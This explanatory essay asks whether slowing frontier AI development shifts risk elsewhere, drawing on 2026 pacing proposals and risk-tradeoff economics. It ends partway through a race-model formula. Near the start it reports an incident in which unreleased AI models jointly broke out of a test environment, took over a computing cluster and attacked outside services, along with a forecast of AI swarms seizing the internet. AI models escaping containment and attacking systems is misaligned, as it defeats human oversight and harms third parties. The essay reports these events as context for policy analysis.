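# When slowing frontier AI development creates substitute risks of its own

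## What a slowdown of AI would restrict, and why it might move risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building stronger ones. A few companies do most of this work, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States and several competitors in China. A slowdown is any restriction that makes new frontier capabilities arrive later than they otherwise would. It can be a pause, which stops capability improvement for a time, or pacing, which limits the rate of improvement so that safety work can keep up.

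People who propose a slowdown want to reduce a particular danger (the target risk), but the restriction may also create or enlarge other dangers (substitute risks). If a careful company stops training while a careless rival continues, the rival may reach the next level of capability first. If a government holds back a model that would have found security holes in hospital software, the holes stay open longer. Whether the slowdown still makes the world safer depends on the size of these effects, which depends a good deal on what exactly the restriction stops.

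### How developers build frontier models

A frontier model is a very large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a huge set of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights by training the network. In pretraining, which can occupy a large data centre for months, the network learns to predict text, code and images. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts practice tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

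All of this takes compute, the processing power supplied by specialised chips. A company splits its compute and technical staff between capability research (making the next model stronger), safety research, and serving customers, since each answer a model produces also uses compute. Safety research includes alignment (getting a model to pursue what its developers intend), monitoring, and tests for dangerous abilities. The split can change quickly. When Anthropic postponed its next model in late 2026, it also moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and running finished models to work such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. A restriction on one use therefore frees chips and people for another, and its effect depends partly on where they go.

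Models also do a growing share of the work to build their successors. Samuel Hammond, a policy analyst whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, says companies are close to automating training, creating practice tasks and data, testing, designing algorithms and the low-level code that runs on chips, and searching for better network designs. If each model helps build a better one, which then helps even more with the next, the result is recursive self-improvement.

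The evidence that automation is speeding up AI research is uneven. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reports that the length of software task a model can complete has doubled roughly every seven months. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect full automation of AI research by 2028, while METR, an independent evaluator, projects that AI will do over 99% of the tasks by 2032. In one Anthropic trial on an open problem in AI safety, the company's models achieved a 97% improvement and two human researchers achieved 23%, with each side given five to seven days. Two people are a small comparison group, but the trial's subject matters because automation can speed up safety research as well as capability research. Using data up to August 2026, IFP found only limited evidence that partial automation had already accelerated capabilities in general. But a few weeks later, Anthropic's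 chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI.

A leading AI company's advances soon spread to its competitors. One way followers catch up is through distillation, in which they put many questions to a stronger model and train their own model on the answers. This costs far less than discovering the same abilities from scratch. It requires only ordinary customer access, so a leader can hinder distillation but has trouble preventing it while selling its product. The other way is through open-weight releases, in which a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it and train away its safeguards, and the developer cannot take it back. Hammond worries that defenders have little time to prepare before open-weight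 models match Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. If a slowdown holds back the leader, followers will have fewer new abilities to copy through distillation but more time to copy the existing ones.

### Which dangers a slowdown would target

The first danger in most proposals is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and the developers cannot stop them. In a much-discussed example from July 2026, according to IFP, copies of unreleased OpenAI models worked together to break out of an isolated test environment, took over an OpenAI computing cluster and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Amodei took the incident as a warning about scale, fearing that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could seize control of the whole internet through a network of hijacked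 computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Although the attack is on record, the forecast is Amodei's own judgement, and his essay gives little by which to check the dates.

The second danger is misuse, in which a model obeys a user who wants to break into a power company or make a pathogen. IFP points to research in which current models designed working viral genomes and beat human virologists on questions about complex laboratory protocols. Speed is a worry in what IFP calls "offense-dominant" fields, where defenders cannot develop and deploy protection in time, because faster capability growth shortens the time they have.

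A third concern is that change could come faster than institutions can adapt, even if no model misbehaves and no terrorist obtains one. Hammond argues that because humans worked slowly, there used to be time between models for researchers to probe the new one and for society to harden its systems. Automated research could remove that time. IFP considers a case in which jumps as large as the one Mythos made in hacking ability come every week or every day. It adds that a company whose internal AI is far ahead might gain dangerous economic or political power, though it calls these power risks speculative.

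### How the question became practical

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The leading companies did not pause. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense" at the time, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive to any significant degree, and he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models offer plenty to learn from, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

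The next large appeal came from employees of frontier companies, who published *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. One count put the number of signatories at 1,171, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and IFP later put it above 1,300. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, arguing that every company and country faces intense pressure not to slow down alone. Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted the ability to slow development later rather than a pause now. Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed, had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Senator Bernie Sanders went further after the Hugging Face attack, demanding that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta stop development and reminding them that they had promised to do so if the danger became critical.

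Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. Its plan has three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each frontier company, common standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Within nine hours, Elon Musk of xAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the plan's direction, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Their posts were brief, and none specified a speed.

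Objections came just as fast. David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, highlighted the argument that a slowdown lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins" and, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals*, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

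Beijing objected for a different reason. Amodei had also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The state-backed Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, 2026, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*). A foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" but said all parties should work together on AI (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*). These reactions leave open how China would respond to a limit that bound both countries equally.

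The White House's own response was the Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems;
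- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duty, and none of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", Amodei called it only "a start", and Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

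On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess the risks of their models, have them tested and audited, and give embedded evaluators access. The law would also limit how fast AI may be used to improve AI, so that recursive self-improvement never runs unchecked, and would pace the frontier more generally. Amodei again rejected a pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones.

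Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The 14 days look smaller, since Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters. On 2 December, the mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants development to stop, compared the industry to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

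### What a restriction binds, and whom

People call all of these measures "slowdowns", but they stop different activities in different places, which determines what can be displaced.

| What it binds | Example | Whom it binds | Where the activity can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic's six-week delay | One company | Rivals' training runs |
| Use of AI in AI research | Amodei's proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Frontier companies under one country's law | Developers abroad |
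| Release | OpenAI's lockdown of its Astra model in summer 2026 | One company | Use inside the company; rivals' products |
| Chips | US export controls | Developers in China | Smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad, distillation |
| Data centres | A proposed US ban | Everyone who builds in the country | Sites in other countries |

A restriction can be wasted if it doesn't match the risk it is meant to reduce. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI locked Astra down after judging that it had reached the "critical" threshold in the company's own safety policy. Holding a model back in this way keeps it from criminals but does much less to prevent loss of control during development, since the models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. Restrictions also differ in how much useful work they block. Making a model wait before it may work on AI research leaves it free to serve customers or help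 with safety. IFP objects that a ban on data centres would slow AI research but also remove computing power that could have gone to other problems. It would rather set thresholds for the riskiest automated research and give companies that cross one incentives to move chips and staff into applications or safety work. Capabilities might still improve much faster under such a scheme than they do now.

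Slowdown measures also differ in whom they bind. One company's restraint leaves its competitors free to continue, as one country's law does for foreign developers. Amodei acknowledges that if democracies slow down by more than their companies' lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will pull ahead. A common rule that binds every developer in its scope equally removes the advantage of defecting within that scope. However, it needs some way to check compliance, which is the purpose of Amodei's embedded evaluators, and developers outside its scope can still gain while others slow down.

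A slowdown can therefore move risk in three ways. Work that a careful developer gives up may pass to a less careful one. It may also pass to another country, where the rule does not apply. Third, people may suffer harm that a delayed model would have prevented, because, as Amodei argues, the AI systems that enable attacks are also likely to be among the best tools for defending against them. Even if no risk moved, the benefit of a slowdown would depend on how people used the extra time, so Amodei's complaint about the 2023 letter applies to every slowdown. Developers might use the time to learn how to align the next model. They might also stockpile chips and leap ahead when the restriction ends, while the models already in use remain as dangerous as before.

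## Four ways that reducing one risk can raise another

The usual terms for the side effects of safety measures come from health and environmental policy. Graham and Wiener developed them in *Risk vs. Risk* (1995) with colleagues at the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, through case studies on topics such as hormone therapy, drinking water and pesticides.

The legal scholars Rascoff and Revesz, in *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis*, credit the economist Lester Lave with first explaining the basic idea in 1981. One of his examples was sodium nitrite, a meat preservative that may cause cancer but also prevents botulism, a rare and often fatal form of food poisoning. Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, collected many more examples. In the early 1970s, for instance, a US safety agency ordered manufacturers to treat children's pyjamas with a flame retardant called TRIS. About five years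 later, people began to worry that children could absorb the chemical through their skin and develop cancer.

### The four types

Graham and Wiener call a substitute risk a "countervailing risk" and reserve "risk substitution" for one of its four types. The types differ in whether the new harm is the same kind as the old one and whether it falls on the same people.

| Type | Kind of harm | People harmed | Everyday example | Possible AI example |
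|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | Dieters lose one sweetener suspected of causing cancer and switch to another | Developers stockpile chips during a pause, then advance so abruptly that they are more likely to lose control |
| Risk substitution | Different | Same | Aspirin eases a headache but upsets the stomach | A delay makes loss of control less likely, but hospitals wait longer for a model that would find holes in their software |
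| Risk transfer | Same | Different | Battery recycling moves the danger of lead poisoning to smelter workers and their neighbours | A government reserves a strong hacking model for domestic companies to fix their software, so attackers turn to foreign ones |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Fuel-economy rules cut pollution but lead people to buy smaller cars, which protect them less in a crash | Democracies slow down to prevent loss of control, and an authoritarian state gains a military lead that endangers its neighbours |

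The AI examples are hypothetical, and real cases often fit more than one category. Rascoff and Revesz point out that the people who breathe exhaust fumes are largely the same people who ride in cars, so the fuel-economy case is close to a substitution. The categories are even harder to separate for AI because loss of control, the danger a slowdown targets, could harm everyone, including those who suffer from the slowdown's side effects.

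The distinction between kinds of harm is more useful here. If a careful company stops and a careless rival carries on, the result is an offset, meaning that the same people face the same danger from a different source. An analyst can then compare the two probabilities directly. Comparing a smaller chance of losing control of AI with a larger chance of military coercion is much harder, because it also requires judging how bad each outcome would be.

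Rascoff and Revesz prefer to sort side effects by how directly they follow from a rule. Workers who strip asbestos from a school stir up fibres, so the removal itself creates the danger. A ban on one product creates danger only if customers choose a bad replacement. What they call a lulling effect, in which protection makes people careless, is even less direct. Whipple cites the economist W. Kip Viscusi, who found that accidental poisonings rose with the use of child-resistant packaging and suspected that parents had relaxed. An analyst has to establish more causal links for a less direct effect. Most of the feared side effects of an AI slowdown are among the less direct ones, because they depend on how a rival company or foreign government would respond.

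### How to weigh one risk against another

A measure can be worth taking even if it does some harm. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* ("iatrogenic" means caused by medical care), Wiener compares regulators to doctors, who prescribe drugs with side effects every day. Doctors would leave many patients untreated if they refused to risk any side effect, and would harm many others if they ignored side effects. Wiener wants regulators to make the difference between the target risk they remove and the substitute risk they create as large as possible.

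*Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* (Wiener 2020) lists what a comparison of risks has to cover: the probability and severity of each harm, the number of people exposed, the certainty of the estimates, the type of harm, when it occurs and how fairly it is distributed. These factors can favor different choices. By 1997, according to US government figures that Wiener cites, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Both types saved more people than they killed, but the passenger airbags saved adults while killing children, and many people would object to that even with five adults saved for each child killed.

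Consent can also change how people judge a shift in risk. Whipple describes a 1981 analysis of nine systems for controlling radioactive discharges from nuclear power plants, six of them in use at French reactors. For eight of the nine, the workers who installed or monitored the equipment received more radiation than the public avoided, and for two they received 400 times as much. Whipple sees nothing inherently wrong with this, because workers may know about the danger, agree to it and be paid for it. These conditions usually don't hold for people who live near a reactor, and they don't hold for nearly everyone a frontier AI model could harm.

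The severity of disasters matters as well as the average loss. When the US government built dams to prevent floods, people settled on the flood plains below, and the rare floods that still came did more damage than before. The dams had replaced many small disasters with a few large ones. A slowdown would follow a similar pattern if it made AI progress steadier for several years and then much more abrupt.

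The comparison also has to account for the risks that would exist without the intervention. Critics of hazardous-waste clean-ups often cite injuries to the workers, but Wiener notes that those workers would otherwise have done other jobs with their own dangers. Only the difference in risk counts against the clean-up. Likewise, if a Chinese company trains a powerful model while American companies hold back, the slowdown adds only the risk beyond what that company would have created anyway.

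Since every action has endless consequences, Wiener would have analysts trace a side effect only as far as the likely improvement in the decision justifies the work and the delay. For most of the risks in this literature, officials can correct their mistakes later because accidents and illnesses produce data, but nobody can learn this way from a catastrophe that leaves no survivors. Wiener (2016) argues in *The tragedy of the uncommons* that this inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty itself, is the best reason to act in advance, but that the precautions also need careful analysis because they could cause a catastrophe of their own.

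### Options that lower both risks

Wiener uses a graph to show that a tradeoff involves more than choosing how much of one danger to accept in exchange for the other. The axes measure protection against the target risk and protection against the substitute risk. A curve marks the best combinations that a society can currently achieve with its resources, and moving along it means giving up some of one protection to get more of the other. For example, weaker airbags kill fewer children but save fewer adults.

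Better technology or a better rule can lower the target risk and the substitute risk together. Graham and Wiener call such a measure risk-superior. For example, airbags can adjust to the size of the person in the seat, and children can ride in the back, where they are safer. Both changes protect children without reducing the protection for adults.

Banning sodium nitrite from cured meat would have lowered the risk of cancer but raised the risk of botulism, and the argument over it began as a choice between the two. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, describes how the US Department of Agriculture instead targeted the chemical reaction that made nitrite dangerous. In 1978, the department made meat producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar chemical, which hinders the formation of the cancer-causing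 compounds. It also monitored bacon plants and helped those with problems to fix them. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of measurable amounts of the compounds. The industry eventually cut the nitrite left in cured meat to a fifth of its former level without weakening the protection against botulism.

### Why officials overlook side effects

Many agencies have a narrow job. Congress made one US agency responsible for nuclear power and another for pollution from coal, so neither had much reason to ask which fuel was safer overall. Whipple also gives the example of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which considered two artificial sweeteners, cyclamate and saccharin, several years apart. Animal tests seemed to show that saccharin was more dangerous, but the FDA banned cyclamate and left saccharin on sale, while Canada did the opposite.

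Regulators sometimes ignore a side effect because they believe the law forbids them to consider it. In a case that Rascoff and Revesz discuss, companies challenged new limits on ozone, an air pollutant that damages the lungs but also blocks some ultraviolet light. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) replied that the Clean Air Act let it consider only ozone's harms. Judge Stephen Williams found it "bizarre" that a law for improving health should confine the agency to half of a substance's health effects, and the court told the EPA to study ozone's protective effect too. The agency then concluded that any extra skin cancers and cataracts would be negligible beside the benefits of cleaner air, though some economists thought it had given the evidence too little weight. The companies were right that the EPA had ignored a side effect, but that did not establish how large the side effect was.

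Side effects also go unnoticed when the people they harm have no voice. In *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a 1996 review of Graham and Wiener's book, Esty considers this their most powerful explanation. For example, if a well-organised neighbourhood stops an incinerator, the builder may put it in a poorer neighbourhood with less political influence. If the harm is spread thinly over a large population, few people have enough at stake to complain. Graham and Wiener add that vivid events distort priorities, which is why an oil spill can cause more outrage than years of pollution from burning coal.

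An AI slowdown would also harm people who go unheard. Patients may never learn that a delayed model would have prevented the cyberattack that closed their hospital. But people whom a slowdown saved from a disaster would not know it either, so nobody could lobby on their behalf. AI companies and their investors, by contrast, know that they would lose money from a slowdown.

### What doesn't count as a substitute risk

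A restriction can be a bad idea simply because it fails, without creating a substitute risk. Suppose one company stops training a model, and a competitor with equally good safeguards trains the same model on the same date. The first company has lost money, but the danger is the same as before.

Economic cost is more contentious. Richer people tend to live longer, so an expensive rule might cause some deaths by making people poorer. In 1992 the White House budget office held up limits on more than 600 workplace air contaminants, arguing that workers who lost income would become less healthy. It backed down under pressure from Congress, whose investigators found that it had misapplied the method. Whipple counts deaths from lost income as another kind of risk shift, and so do Rascoff and Revesz, although they doubt that the analysis used to estimate these deaths is sound. Graham and Wiener leave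 them out because any costly policy could have this effect, even one unrelated to safety.

Their approach is the better one for AI. A slowdown could cost companies and their customers a great deal of money, and any decision about whether to adopt it should take that into account. But an analyst who counts the money as a cost and then also converts it into deaths is counting the same loss twice. Converting costs into deaths would also make every expensive restriction create a substitute risk by definition, so the term would no longer distinguish some expensive restrictions from others.

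Restricting a product creates a substitute risk when the product was preventing harm. Wiener mentions asbestos, which worked so well in brake linings that a ban might have caused more road deaths. By contrast, if a slowdown delays a model that edits home videos more quickly, customers lose something they would have enjoyed but are in no more danger. Of the benefits lost by slowing AI, only protection from harm can offset a gain in safety on the same scale.

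### "It won't work" and "it will make things worse"

Opponents of a restriction often move between two claims that the economist Albert Hirschman separated in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). The futility argument is that a reform will leave the problem as it was, and the perversity argument is that it will make the problem worse. Hirschman also described a jeopardy argument, that a reform endangers something valuable society already has. In Graham and Wiener's terms, perversity is an offset larger than the original gain, while jeopardy is closer to a substitution or a transformation.

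Whipple's cases show how the evidence for these claims differs. Engineers improved tractors for decades, yet the rate of fatal tractor accidents stayed roughly constant from 1920 to the late 1960s. One possible reason is that farmers used the safer machines on more dangerous ground. A flat accident rate gives some support to a futility argument but none to the claim that safer tractors killed more farmers. A perversity argument needs evidence of an increase. Researchers at the University of California at Santa Barbara compared bicycle accidents from year to year with five safety measures, including wider bikeways and traffic circles, and found that the measures had mostly increased accidents. Even this is weak support, since the researchers could not be sure of the reason and cycling was becoming more popular at the time.

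Evidence that AI development would continue elsewhere supports the futility argument, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be harmful. To show that, an opponent must also show that the relocated work would be more dangerous than the work it replaced, that progress would become more abrupt, or that people would lose protection they need. The less work relocates, the more dangerous it must be for the move to raise total risk. David Sacks's warning that a slowdown lets less scrupulous adversaries catch up is a perversity argument, and it depends as much on the adversaries being less scrupulous as on their catching up.

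### Why side benefits count too

In 2002, Rascoff and Revesz argued that the method was biased against regulation. Its users looked for the harmful side effects of a rule and ignored the helpful ones, so they kept finding that rules were worse than they had seemed. Yet side benefits are common. Limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which governments adopted to clean the air, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Power companies that burn less coal to cut greenhouse gases also emit less of other pollutants. Even the comparison with medicine supports the point, since doctors first gave aspirin for pain and fever and later found that it helps prevent heart attacks.

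Rascoff and Revesz attribute the bias to the method's history. It became popular during two campaigns for deregulation, after Ronald Reagan's election in 1980 and after the Republicans won Congress in 1994. Its supporters wanted reasons to reject rules, and later users with different politics picked up the habit. The White House office that reviewed new rules then reinforced the bias by asking about extra harms but not extra benefits.

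Graham and Wiener mentioned side benefits ("coincident risk reductions") but expected them to be rarer than side harms. They reasoned that organised groups press officials to shift risks onto people with no say, while no comparable force creates unexpected benefits. If officials noticed a side benefit, they would either ask its beneficiaries for political support or scale back the rule to avoid providing the benefit for free.

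Rascoff and Revesz have good answers to each step. The argument about unheard losers applies only when the harm moves to different people, so it covers at most transfers and transformations. Industry and environmental groups usually fight over a rule, which makes it harder for any one group to shift its risks to others unnoticed. Groups that want a rule also have strong reason to advertise its side benefits, since the beneficiaries may become allies. And officials often couldn't remove a side benefit if they tried. For example, a limit on sulphur dioxide from power plants can also reduce greenhouse gases, and it is hard to see how anyone would keep the first effect and cancel the second.

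This refutes the claim that there is a general reason to expect more harm than benefit. It doesn't show that harms and benefits are equally common, because Rascoff and Revesz give examples for their side but don't count cases. Their proposal doesn't depend on a count, because they want agencies to look for both kinds of effect in each case and go by what they find.

Wiener later replied that *Risk vs. Risk* had already called for a full analysis of harms and benefits, and that Revesz had since developed the point in more detail. This is fair about the principle, though the book had also given readers a reason not to expect many benefits. On the charge of political bias, Wiener had written in 1998 that risk regulation over the previous three decades had almost surely done more good than harm. Wiener also pointed out that liberals worry about side effects too, when the policies are dams, police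 chases or long prison sentences.

Other critics doubted the examples themselves. Hansen, von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, reviewed numerous cases that people had cited as tradeoffs and concluded that only a small number were real ones. In some, the supposed new danger did not exist or never occurred. In many, a safer alternative had been available when officials made the decision. But if officials overlook a safe alternative and people switch to a dangerous one, those people are still harmed, even though the harm was avoidable. The review therefore supports searching for risk-superior options before giving up on a restriction. Hansen and colleagues also wanted regulators to consider possible tradeoffs in every decision.

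Hansen and Tickner studied how often governments had acted against dangers that weren't real. They examined 88 alleged false alarms and accepted four. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real dangers, and in another third the evidence was still unsettled. They accepted a false alarm only if scientists had at least "high confidence" that the danger did not exist, so some of the unsettled cases may yet prove to be false alarms. One of the four was saccharin, which probably never posed a cancer risk to people, although critics had long used the switch from cyclamate to saccharin as a textbook case of replacing one cancer risk with another. Another was the swine flu programme of 1976, in which the US government vaccinated 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. Whipple notes that the vaccine caused numerous cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Because there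 was no epidemic to prevent, the programme had no benefit to offset this harm.

Both kinds of error are possible with AI, so an analyst has to count every important side effect, whether it raises or lowers risk. For example, a rule might delay models with strong hacking abilities to make loss of control less likely. Hospitals would then wait longer for a tool that finds the holes in their software, which is a substitute risk. They would also have more time to fix those holes by other means before criminals obtained a similar tool, which is a side benefit. Whether the hospitals end up safer depends on how long the rule delays defenders and attackers, and an analyst who considers only one of those delays has decided the answer in advance.

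## How to tell whether a restriction raises total risk

Suppose a country stops its companies from carrying out 100 large training runs, each of which would have caused one unit of expected harm (the probability of each bad outcome multiplied by its severity, then added together). The restriction removes 100 units of risk. Now suppose 25 of the runs take place abroad, at companies whose runs are three times as dangerous. Those runs add back 75 units, so total risk falls by 25 units even though each run that moved became more dangerous.

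### The break-even condition

The same calculation works for any restriction. Let A be the amount of activity the restriction removes where it applies, and d the risk per unit of that activity. The restriction then removes A × d of risk there. The leakage rate, L, is the share of the removed activity that reappears elsewhere. The relative danger, k, is the risk per unit in the new place divided by d. Leakage therefore adds back L × k × A × d of risk.

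Two other terms complete the sum. Forgone protection, F, is the harm that the restricted technology would have prevented and now doesn't. B stands for the restriction's side benefits. Total risk falls if the additions are smaller than the reductions:

L × k × A × d + F < A × d + B

Dividing by A × d and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

L × k < 1 + (B − F) / (A × d)

The left side is the fraction of the removed risk that comes back through relocation. The right side is 1 if forgone protection and side benefits cancel out. It is below 1 if the forgone protection is larger, and above 1 if the side benefits are larger.

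In the example, L × k is 0.25 × 3, or 0.75, so the restriction helps. But if the missing models would also have prevented 30 units of harm, the restriction adds 105 units of harm and removes 100, a net loss of 5 percent. Side benefits worth 10 units would change this to a net gain of 5 percent. These numbers are illustrative, as are those in the table, which shows the relative danger at which a restriction stops helping.

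| Leakage rate | Break-even k if B and F cancel out | Break-even k if F exceeds B by 30% of the removed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 7 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.7 |

A worse substitute therefore doesn't prove by itself that a restriction backfires. Showing that foreign developers are three times as dangerous establishes k but not L. If nothing else changes, total risk rises only if more than a third of the work moves. A restriction can also backfire with no leakage at all. Banning a vaccine that has a rare side effect could cause many deaths even if nobody made the vaccine anywhere else.

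### How much activity leaks

Economists have studied leakage most closely in climate policy. A carbon tax or a cap on emissions raises costs for the companies it covers, so they may lose customers to foreign competitors or build their next plant abroad. They also burn less fuel, which can lower the world price and lead other countries to burn more. An AI slowdown could have a similar effect if the companies that slowed down bought fewer chips and rivals could then buy them more cheaply.

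Branger and Quirion (2014), in *Would Border Carbon Adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?*, define the leakage ratio as the increase in emissions in the rest of the world divided by the reduction in the countries that adopted the policy. If those countries cut 100 tonnes and the others add 20, leakage is 20 percent. Because this ratio counts tonnes of carbon rather than tonnes of steel or cement, it already combines L and k. If a quarter of a country's steelmaking moves (L = 0.25) to mills that emit twice as much per tonne of steel (k = 2), carbon leakage is 50 percent. AI has no common unit of harm, so an analyst has to estimate L and k separately.

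Branger and Quirion collected 310 estimates of carbon leakage from 25 studies. The estimates typically lie between 5 and 25 percent, with a mean of 14. A newer review, *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026), covers 25 modelling studies of emission permit markets and finds a range from −8 to 90 percent, with a mean of 27. One study of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, found leakage as high as 130 percent, which would mean that the policy increased global emissions. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) describes the rate as subject to significant uncertainty.

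Coverage explains part of the variation. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, leakage falls by almost 5 percentage points when a policy covers another 10 percent of world emissions. One study estimated that leakage through lost competitiveness would drop from 28 percent to 3 percent if China joined the European Union's efforts. The level of the carbon price made almost no difference. If AI works similarly, leakage will depend more on how many developers a slowdown covers than on how strict it is.

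Models can be wrong, and studies of what happened after governments introduced permit markets found different results. Chen and colleagues found no significant effect on international trade but clear evidence that companies had shifted investment to places without a carbon market. The lack of a trade effect may be weak evidence, because Europe gave vulnerable industries generous free permits during most of the years studied. A company can also keep an old factory running while it builds the next one elsewhere. For AI, this suggests watching where companies plan new data centres as well as where they train models now.

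### Why leakage can be negative

Sometimes a restriction also reduces the activity outside its scope. In *Negative Leakage*, Fullerton, Karney and Baylis (2011) show how this can happen in a simple model of two industries, one of which faces a higher carbon tax. Both use carbon and draw on a fixed supply of capital. The tax makes the first industry's product more expensive, so customers buy more from the second, whose emissions rise. But the first industry also replaces carbon with capital, for instance by building wind turbines. This leaves less capital for the second industry, which lowers its output and emissions. The economists call this the abatement resource effect.

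Leakage is negative if the taxed industry can replace carbon with capital more easily than customers can replace its product. In one set of examples, the tax rises by 10 percent and customers don't switch easily. As replacing carbon gets easier, the change in the untaxed industry's emissions goes from a rise of about 1 percent to a fall of about 4 percent. *Can a Unilateral Carbon Tax Reduce Emissions Elsewhere?* (Elliott and Fullerton, 2013) confirmed that the same two factors matter in a much larger model with many countries and goods.

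In a follow-up, *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy*, Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2013) worked out when the tax increases total emissions. In their model, this happens only if the untaxed industry is the more carbon-intensive of the two and customers switch to it readily enough. They also found that negative leakage always comes with an economic loss, before counting any climate benefit, because both industries shrink.

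There are other ways for leakage to become negative. A carbon tax, for example, can lead to cleaner technology that untaxed companies copy. Trailing AI companies also copy from leaders, so a slower leader gives them less to copy. If chips were scarce, a company that moved its chips into safety research and kept buying more could also leave fewer for its rivals.

Competition can produce negative leakage. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan simulates three companies that each put half of their compute into capability research, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. When one company cuts its share to almost nothing, the other two reduce theirs to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. Companies in this model race harder when they have more rivals, so one company's near-withdrawal leads the others to slow down. But when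 the commercial prize is smaller, mild restraint by one company makes the others speed up. The scenario is illustrative, so it shows that negative leakage is possible for AI but not that it is likely.

### When danger depends on who arrives first

Adding up units makes sense when each unit adds to the damage. A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet whoever emits it, and each additional hacking model that criminals obtain may enable more attacks. Loss of control could work differently. If the first company to build a vastly superhuman system loses control of it, the systems its rivals would have finished a year later hardly matter. If the company keeps control, it might be able to protect everyone from the less safe systems that follow.

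Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the precipice* (2013) models AI development as a race in which teams are tempted to skimp on safety to finish first. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a later version of this model, in which the chance of disaster depends only on how safe the winner is. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) makes a related assumption for two competing firms, that the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm's capability exceeds what current safety knowledge can handle.

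The leakage rate can be misleading in such a race. A rival could double its research without changing the risk if it still finished second, while a small amount of extra research could matter enormously if it decided the winner. The quantity to calculate is the chance of catastrophe averaged over who arrives first:

risk = p × a + (1 − p) × b

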